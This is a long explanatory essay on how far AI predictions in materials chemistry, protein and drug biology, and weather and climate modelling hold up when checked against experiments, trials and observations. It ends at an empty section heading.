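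Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with properties that users request. In January 2025 its developers reported making a disordered form of one of its proposals, a very hard oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆). In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this material was not new. Chemists had described a disordered oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and that compound was in MatterGen's training data. The developers had compared MatterGen's proposals with a reference collection that included the 1971 compound, but the comparison missed the match. Juelsholt attributes this to disorder and to the orientation of the two published structures, which look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees.

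Juelsholt also refitted the developers' X-ray data. Tantalum should occupy 33 percent of the metal sites in the predicted compound and 50 percent in the old one. The new fit gave 43 percent, slightly closer to the old compound. The original fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt concedes that the 43 percent may also be inaccurate, because the developers did not describe their instrument.

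Nobody had reported the exact ratio in TaCr₂O₆ before. But tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, so a computer could propose any number of "new" compounds by changing the ratio slightly. One of them might still be worth having if it were better than the rest, but this one was less stiff than the known compound, with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals against 181. MatterGen's developers had acknowledged the problem of disorder. Apart from some iron oxides that the developers had flagged, Juelsholt found no other public MatterGen proposal that duplicates a known compound.

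### Thirty-four attempts in Florida

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a more systematic test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, in November 2026. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large DFT databases listed as stable or nearly so. None of the databases was GNoME's. The researchers melted the elements together with an electric arc, reheated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered structures. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

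| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A new compound in a predicted structure | 3 |
| A predicted structure already known at that composition or a related one | 3 |
| The right compound in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Products that the researchers could not identify | 4 |

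The three clear successes were GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Three of the ten disordered results are uncertain, because the X-ray data fit the ordered and disordered versions equally well.

Disorder therefore explains fewer than half of the failures. When a sample separates into several substances, the calculated energies may have been wrong, or the calculations may have left out an important competing substance. There is reason to doubt the databases, because 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one of them are stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

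The experiments also tested Jakob and colleagues' classifier, which gave 14 of the 34 compounds a better than even chance of being disordered. None of the 14 formed as predicted, and nine produced a disordered version. Di Gianluca and colleagues then combined three criteria that anyone can check before trying to make a compound: a disorder probability below 20 percent, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and a structure whose atoms would return to their positions if slightly displaced. Eleven of the targets met all three. Eight of those eleven formed, either as predicted or in another ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. The criteria separated the compounds well, but the researchers found them using the same 34 results, so they will probably do less well on new compounds. Three of the eight were also already known compounds.

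### Why did another group succeed 15 times out of 16?

Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gautier and colleagues, who tried to make 16 predicted compounds by much the same method. Fifteen formed in the predicted ordered structure, and none of these had been reported before. Gautier and colleagues studied only one chemical family, compounds of three elements in equal proportions with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. They also calculated the energies of the competing substances instead of taking them from a database.

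Narayan and colleagues took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides but made none of the 15 compounds they attempted, so more careful calculation can't be the whole explanation.

Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the choice of family helped, because chemists already have good intuitions about which of its members are stable. That would raise the positive predictive value, since a larger share of the proposals would be true before anyone ran a test. The margins were also much larger. The six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the median for the eight compounds that formed in Florida. An error of 20 or 30 meV per atom would eliminate many of the margins in the databases, but a compound with a margin of 130 would still be well below the hull. Disorder was also a smaller threat, since Jakob and colleagues' classifier gives 10 of the 15 compounds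 a disorder probability below 20 percent.

These advantages occurred together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to test predictions with equally large margins in a family that chemists know less well.

The figure of 15 out of 16 is therefore poor evidence for trusting GNoME. Merchant and colleagues present its ability to predict crystals with five or more elements as one of its main strengths, but disorder is most common in those crystals, and chemists have the least experience with them.

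### What is left for experts to judge

An experiment shows that heating certain ingredients in a certain way gives a powder with certain X-ray peaks, so a failed attempt does not show that the predicted compound cannot exist. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures to slow reactions and report that two of the missing targets appeared after people reground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures. One of the two was Mg₃NiO₄, but Leeman and colleagues again see only a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years.

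Identifying the powder takes judgment about which alternatives to consider, and sometimes a different instrument. Iron and cobalt atoms differ by only one electron, so X-rays hardly distinguish them. In two of the Florida compounds, the peaks that show whether iron and cobalt are ordered would be at most 0.04 percent as strong as the tallest peak. Neutrons can distinguish some pairs of metals that are nearly indistinguishable with X-rays. Measurements on a single crystal are usually more reliable than those on a powder, but researchers may not be able to grow one.

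Synthesizing a compound cannot show whether it is new, because that depends on whether the literature already reports it. Di Gianluca and colleagues had tried to exclude known compounds by searching the databases, but later found papers reporting three of the compounds they made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labeled it theoretical.

Analyzing the samples is slow, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyze every sample. The A-Lab ran for 17 days, and the correction to its paper came almost 26 months after publication. AI systems may also speed up the analysis. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to run refinements and search the literature, but they checked its output against the measurements and made the final choice of every structure themselves.

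## When do predictions and discoveries by opaque models hold up in biology?

Biologists who predict protein structures have a fairer test than chemists who predict crystals, because they can compare their predictions with unpublished structures. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured or are about to measure. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. The measured structures can't be in anyone's training data, and the groups can't choose easy proteins or leave out the ones they got wrong.

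To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the measured structure and calculate what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.) The score is the average of the four percentages. AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100. For the hardest proteins, which resembled no protein with a known structure, it was 87.

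CASP measures how well a method performs on average across about a hundred proteins. Someone who looks up one protein in AlphaFold's database needs to know how far to trust that prediction, so the database provides a confidence score.

### What the confidence score covers

AlphaFold gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbors will match a measured structure. The network learned to make this estimate from proteins with known structures. The developers call scores above 90 "very high". Scores below 50 often mark stretches of protein with no fixed shape. In human proteins, about 36 percent of amino acids score above 90, and another 22 percent score between 70 and 90.

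pLDDT estimates how well each part of a protein is placed relative to its neighbors, so it can be high throughout a protein whose overall shape is wrong. A drawing of an arm could likewise show the forearm and upper arm correctly but bend the elbow at the wrong angle. AlphaFold's predicted aligned error is a separate score that estimates how far out of place one part of the protein would be if another part were lined up correctly. A reader who looks only at the pLDDT colors on the database's pictures will miss this second score.

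*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with X-ray data from 102 crystals. Crystallographers turn such data into a map of where a crystal's electrons are, and then fit a structure into the map. The researchers calculated their maps without the published structures, so that the maps would not favor those structures over AlphaFold's. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well, but the average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Even some parts that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence were distorted, turned the wrong way or wrong in their details. About 10 percent of the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to make them unsuitable for detailed work such as drug design.

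Some of this disagreement arises because proteins flex. Structures of the same protein measured in two different crystals typically differ by about 0.6 ångströms, compared with 1.0 ångströms between AlphaFold's predictions and the published structures. AlphaFold2 also does not account for the metals, drugs and other molecules that may be attached to a protein and change its shape.

Whether these errors matter depends on the use. A biologist who wants to know a protein's rough shape, or which part of it faces outward, can tolerate an error of one ångström. The same error is often too large for a chemist fitting a drug into a protein's binding pocket, because the bonds that hold the drug in place depend on distances of about three ångströms.

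### Unfamiliar drugs and ruined pockets

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and several similar models predict how a protein and a small molecule such as a drug fit together. *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models on 2,600 measured pairs that became public after the models' training data ended.

A cutoff date alone is weak protection against testing models on familiar structures, because many new structures closely resemble old ones. Drug companies may publish the same protein dozens of times with slightly different drugs attached. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by how similar they were to anything in the training data. The models did well on familiar pairs, but their accuracy fell steeply as the pairs became less familiar. The researchers concluded that the models had largely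 memorized how molecules sit in protein pockets. This is a problem for drug designers, who usually want a molecule that nobody has tried.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested more directly whether such models had learned any physics, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and changed the amino acids that hold the ATP in place. When they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, most of what holds the ATP was gone, but the models still put it in the same place. They also tried filling the pocket with bulky amino acids, which left no room for the ATP. The models still tended to put it there, and in some predictions atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

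This test is like covering the ruler in photographs of moles. The result is evidence against the idea that these models contain a general principle of binding, which would matter to anyone who thinks their untested predictions are knowledge.

The models may still be useful for ordinary proteins, since no drug designer would enter a protein with its whole pocket replaced. But designers do care about small changes, because tumors often become resistant to a drug through a mutation that changes one amino acid in the pocket. If a model's predictions don't reflect the loss of the entire pocket, they can hardly be relied on to reflect a change that small.

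### Weaker cases: gene switching and enzyme functions

Biologists would also like to predict what happens to a cell when they switch genes on or off. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so several groups have trained large networks on data from millions of cells to predict the results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven such models with very simple alternatives in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

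In one of their datasets, experimenters had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukemia cells, and measured the activity of about 19,000 genes. The deep-learning models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half. The simple alternative multiplied the two single-gene effects. For example, if switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, this method predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. All the deep-learning models had larger errors than this method.

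Combining the effects of single genes can't reveal interactions, where two genes together do something that their separate effects would not suggest. Interactions are what biologists most want a complex model to find, but the models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change in the cell. None of the models consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training results at predicting the effect of a gene absent from the training experiments.

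Since then the argument has partly moved to how to score the predictions. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that common scores can't distinguish good models from uninformative ones. Suppose that switching on a gene changes the expression of 50 of 10,000 other genes by 2 units each and doesn't affect the rest. A baseline that predicts no change has an average squared error of 0.02. A model that correctly identifies all 50 changes, but is typically off by 0.2 units on every gene, has an error of 0.04, so it scores worse than the baseline even though it identifies the changes a biologist would want to know about.

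This doesn't account for the models' poor results in the comparison on interactions, which directly tested whether they could find the surprising cases. Newer models are also trained on more data. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained a model called State on more than 100 million treated cells and reported in 2025 that it beat simple baselines. But State's main task is easier, because it predicts how a treatment already tried on some kinds of cell will affect another kind.

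A model can also look successful because people test few of its predictions. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a network trained on a database of some 22 million enzymes to predict what enzymes do. The researchers reported new functions for about 450 enzymes and tested three in the laboratory, apparently with success. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked the list and found that 135 of the functions were already in the database. Another 148 were implausibly repetitive, with the same very specific function assigned as many as 12 times in one bacterium. One of the laboratory successes was also doubtful, because the enzyme was some 10,000 times less active than the one known to perform that function.

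Even if three predictions had been drawn at random and all had proved correct, the error rate could still have been 60 percent. It took somebody who knew the bacterium well to see what was wrong with the other predictions.

### Drug candidates from two AI scientists

Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, are AI systems that propose scientific ideas for people to test. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026, and *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents* (2026) summarizes them. In Co-Scientist, groups of agents generate hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Robin has two agents that search the literature and a third that analyzes laboratory data.

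Co-Scientist suggested treating acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, with KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme cells use to respond to stress. Nobody had tried it against this cancer. In laboratory cultures, it killed leukemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. Robin was asked to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris with ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Treated cells took up 1.89 times as much debris as untreated ones. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, which showed a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene already linked to the disease.

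The experiments tested whether the drugs have these effects on cells in a dish, not whether either drug helps patients. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people. The ABCA1 gene became more active after treatment with ripasudil, but the drug might work in some other way. Researchers could check by blocking ABCA1 and seeing whether the drug still has its effect.

People chose the diseases and did the laboratory work. Robin ranked its own candidates, and the researchers tested drugs from near the top of its list. Cancer specialists reviewed Co-Scientist's suggestions before any drug went to the laboratory, according to Google's 2025 preprint. That was sensible, but the results therefore reflect the specialists' judgment as well as the system's. If the specialists removed most of the bad suggestions, the share of good ones would be higher among those tested than in Co-Scientist's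 raw output.

Co-Scientist also had a test that was closer to a blind one. A team led by José Penadés at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses. When the researchers asked Co-Scientist how this DNA spreads, it ranked the same explanation first. However, the team had already reported in 2023 that the DNA takes tails from viruses, so Co-Scientist only had to infer that the tails come from different viruses. That is useful, but much less than working out the whole mechanism.

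In a commentary accompanying the two papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine similarly writes that the ideas from both systems that passed their tests mostly recombine facts already in the literature. This makes the findings less original but easier to check, because a biologist can look up each fact and judge whether the combination makes sense.

Robin's developers say it cuts the mental work of a discovery cycle from about 900 hours to less than two. If that is roughly right, laboratories will soon have many more plausible ideas than they can test, and will have to rely on rankings from systems like Robin to decide which to ignore.

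### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that became a tool for editing genes. The company named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In ART, the gene for the reverse transcriptase sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA sequence.

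*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats and searched the literature.

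People then took over directing the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report as saying that in this second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The announcement suggests a smaller role for the scientists, limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

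Some parts of the finding are better supported than others. Anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats. Laboratory tests showed that cells copy the row of repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably has a use for them. But Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. The comparison with CRISPR rests on how the parts are arranged, but ART has none of the genes that CRISPR systems carry beside their repeats.

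Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does. This fits the history of CRISPR. Researchers noticed the repeats many years before anyone knew their purpose, though noticing them was a necessary first step. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read Anthropic's preprint, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

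Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, made a more serious complaint. He told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this work, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used such conversations to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) republished the story. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems."

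Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. No public evidence shows that Mestre's conversations reached the model, but outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's denial without seeing the training data.

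The two accounts are compatible. Mestre's team in Copenhagen could have found the repeats first without publishing, and Claude could have found them again from public DNA sequences. If so, Mestre's work supports the claim that the pattern is real. His complaint concerns whether the finding was new and whether Claude made it independently. Neither a laboratory test nor an agent's literature search could have settled those questions, since a literature search can't find unpublished results.

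ART is an odd example of a finding that humans can't understand, because biologists can see the repeats as easily as Claude did. Neither they nor Claude can explain what the repeats are for.

### Scoring answers that experts could not find

Researchers can grade an AI's answer to a question that no expert could solve if they know the correct answer some other way. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real biological data whose answers are known from how the data were made or from a separate test. For example, an experimenter disables one gene in a batch of cells and records the activity of all the others. The question is which gene was disabled. The experimenter knows because she did it, even if no expert could work it out from the recordings. Another question is which virus a patient has, and a separate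 laboratory test of the same sample has already identified it.

CASP works on the same principle, since its answers also come from measurements. BioMysteryBench applies it to many kinds of question and scores only the final answer, so a model can use any method. The question writers also had to show that the data contained some trace of the answer.

Up to five experts tried each question. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and nobody solved the other 23. The best model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, solved an average of 30 percent of those 23 over five attempts at each. According to Anthropic, the models often succeeded by recalling facts from a huge number of papers, or by trying several methods and choosing the answer on which the methods converged.

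Anthropic says that on some tasks its models outperform panels of five experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts because it covers only the 23 questions they failed. Five other experts would probably have solved a few of them. A fair comparison would also count the questions that the experts solved and the model missed.

The models were also much less dependable on the hard questions. Among the expert-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it was right in at least four of five attempts on 86 percent. On the hard questions, that share fell to 44 percent, and on another 44 percent it was right only once or twice. (Claude Mythos Preview wrote this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers thought it held up.) A benchmark still gives a fifth of a point for one correct answer in five attempts, but a researcher who doesn't know the answer would have several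 different answers and no good way to choose among them.

The method works only for questions whose answers someone has fixed in advance, so a good score is only indirect evidence about a model's answers to other questions, such as how metformin works.

### Testing designed proteins

Designing a protein that sticks to another protein is a common early step in making a drug, and a laboratory can check each design directly. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a trial in which two Claude models designed such proteins, called binders, for 15 targets. The models chose where on the target each binder should attach, ran existing specialist programs to generate and screen designs, and decided which designs to submit. People supplied a long prompt and a lot of computing power, then left the models to work.

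Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv did not know which model had designed which protein. It measured how strongly each one bound to its target at five concentrations, taking each measurement twice. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8 percent) bound.

| Setup | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
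| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Typical of recent design projects, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

The first three figures are solid because they come from blind measurements by outside laboratories. Comparing them with the last figure, the typical rate, is less reliable because that rate comes from a public collection of projects with other targets, older tools and different budgets, while Claude could use up to 12,500 hours on a high-end chip in a single session. Measuring Claude's own contribution would require giving human designers the same targets, programs and computing time. Adaptyv also found that Claude's best binders were stronger than the winners of five of its six earlier design competitions, but it sells laboratory tests to people who design proteins with AI and so has a commercial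 interest in favorable results.

Hit rates varied so much between targets that the 26.8 percent average is a poor guide to how well the method will work on a new one. For some targets, as many as 90 percent of the designs in a batch bound. For a bacterial protein called MBP, none of 90 designs did. If every design had an independent 26.8 percent chance of success, 90 failures in a row would have a probability of less than one in a trillion, so something about MBP made the method fail. Anthropic points to its smooth surface, which gives a binder little to hold. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

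This uncertainty does little harm to a designer. Nearly three quarters of the designs failed, but laboratory tests identified the failures, leaving a list of proteins that measurably bind. Much lower hit rates also do little harm. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) describes models that generated about 700,000 possible genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers made 285 of them, and 16 (under 6 percent) produced working viruses. AlphaFold's predictions are much more accurate, but most of its users can't quickly find out which ones are wrong.

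The tests show that a protein binds to its target. Developing it into a medicine would also require showing that it has a useful effect in cells, is safe, and can be manufactured.

### A drug in clinical trials

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone much further. The disease scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients with the disease.

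A 12-week trial in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo. It mainly tested safety, but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.

As with metformin, a randomized trial can show that the drug works even if no one understands how a computer came up with it. Because the trial assigns the drug at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and those differences matter less as the groups grow. If the treated patients then do clearly better, the drug is the likely cause.

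This trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. The published 95 percent ranges were 11 to 186 milliliters for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo. By a rough calculation from these, the difference between the groups was 119 milliliters, with a range from slightly below zero to nearly 250. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. It lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind meant to establish whether a drug works.

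If that trial succeeds, the result will be much weaker evidence about the software than about the drug. To judge the software, people would need to know how many of its other suggestions had failed, including the ones that were never tested in patients.

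## Can AI models be trusted about a climate nobody has observed?

People can score Thursday's weather forecast on Friday. A weather service that issues one forecast a day has more than 3,600 scored forecasts after ten years, which is enough to learn how often its model is right and when it fails. But a climate projection might describe temperatures in 2080 if carbon dioxide reaches a certain level, and governments have to decide about power stations and sea walls long before anyone can score that projection.

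Researchers now use AI models both to forecast weather and to project climate. The models have an excellent record on ordinary weather, but that record comes from the climate of recent decades, and a much warmer world would be a large distribution shift. Researchers can't yet check projections for 2080 against observations, so they imitate unfamiliar conditions by withholding extreme events from a model's training data or by running the model with an artificially warm ocean.

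### Learning from past weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible for one such model, ACE2. Simplified, it is

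average of ‖x(t + 6 hours) − f(x(t), b(t))‖²

where x is the state of the atmosphere (temperature, wind, humidity and so on at every point of a grid), f is the network, and b stands for outside conditions such as the temperature of the sea surface. To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Nobody gives the network the laws of motion.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced a hybrid model called NeuralGCM. Its dynamical core solves the standard equations for large-scale air movement, and a neural network supplies the effects of everything else, including clouds and radiation.

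ACE2 is an emulator, a fast network that imitates a slower model. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report that it has 450 million weights and can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. Some versions learn from the output of SHiELD, a conventional physics-based model, while ACE2-ERA5 learns from ERA5. In most of the warming tests described below, researchers prescribe the sea surface temperature and the model computes the atmosphere above it.

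### Hiding the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers, so the researchers removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly excludes storms of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. To account for this, they also trained copies of the model on data that included the strong storms but had an equal amount of other data removed at random. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

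Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometers per hour in a single day. Copies of an AI weather model trained with strong storms forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and in almost every run the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa. Copies trained without strong storms never predicted a pressure below 980 hPa in five days, so they forecast a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one. When the researchers started these copies from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the copies predicted that it would weaken.

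The same copies forecast ordinary weather and the storms' tracks as well as the others did, so someone who looked only at the usual accuracy scores would not have noticed anything wrong.

The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean in the training data. Copies trained without strong storms in the western Pacific could still forecast some there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, they did about as well as copies trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can be just as low, because different processes drive them. The model could apply what it had learned to a new region, but not to tropical storms stronger than any in its training data.

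Emulators are attractive for climate research partly because they can generate thousands of years of weather, which people could use to estimate how often the rarest storms occur. But if an emulator can't produce storms stronger than those in forty years of data, running it for longer won't help.

FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme event. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the models' training data included strong storms, so this doesn't show that they could forecast such storms without having trained on any.

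### Record heat and how to score it

Real weather also goes beyond the training data when places break their records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, HRES. A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records at many neighboring points.

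Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking temperatures at almost every forecast range. The further the temperature went past the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison is unfair. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES produces one physically possible outcome. Suppose that when a physics-based model forecasts 10 degrees above normal, the actual temperature is on average 8 degrees above. A network trained on squared error will forecast 8, and its error over all such days will be smaller. But on the days that reach 10 or more, the forecast of 10 will have the smaller error, even though it used no extra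 information.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also scored the cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score designed to compare the two kinds of forecast fairly. It finds that GraphCast and Fuxi are the most informative about extremes in most settings.

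Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models that give probabilities. They tested two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based runs for 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems' scores were 24 and 21 percent better than the ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, while 9 to 21 percent were hotter than every forecast in the AI systems' own sets. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based runs cut their share of missed records to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI systems still had better Brier scores.

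The ground truth for extremes is itself uncertain. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which had 795,818 heat records for 2022. The ERA5 reanalysis had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. The AI systems lost much of their lead when scored against ERA5, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble did better. They came out ahead again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less than in the original comparison.

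The best recent AI models therefore seem to forecast record heat a few days ahead at least as well as physics-based ones. This is only limited support for using them on future climates. A temperature that would be a record in London is common on summer afternoons in many other places, so the data used to train a global model includes many examples of it. Weather forecasts also start from measurements of today's atmosphere, which already reflect the warming so far, whereas a simulation of the 2080s has no measurements of that decade's atmosphere to start from.

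### Warming the ocean

Some AI models underestimate even the warming that has already happened. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg, 2025) found that FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and ACE2 predict temperatures that are too low, resembling the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

A standard test for climate models is to warm the whole sea surface by 2 or 4 °C. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, gave this test to eight AI models from six groups. All eight learned from ERA5 up to about 2014, and the researchers also checked them against the decade that followed. On average conditions in the past, most were closer to ERA5 than a conventional model was, although nobody had fitted the conventional model to ERA5. The models then diverged when the sea warmed:

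| AI models | Observed warming of 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions), DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Cools, implausibly |

Nobody has observed a world with a uniformly warmer ocean, so Henn and colleagues compared the AI models with a conventional model and with theoretical predictions. If a model cools the land when the ocean warms, that is still strong evidence against it, because theory predicts that land warms more than sea (land is drier), and this pattern appears in both conventional models and ERA5.

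Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, found another impossible result in cBottle. When they made the sea 2 °C warmer everywhere, the energy the simulated Earth absorbed rose by more than the energy it gave off, which would make a real ocean heat up without limit. When they warmed only patches of the sea, as El Niño does, cBottle's results were sensible.

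Prescribing the sea temperature can also hide errors. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) describes joining ACE2 to a physics-based ocean model. The combined model ran stably for a hundred simulated years, but in simulations of the recent past the sea surface wrongly cooled after 1980, apparently because ACE2 let too little sunlight reach it.

### Why the past cannot settle it

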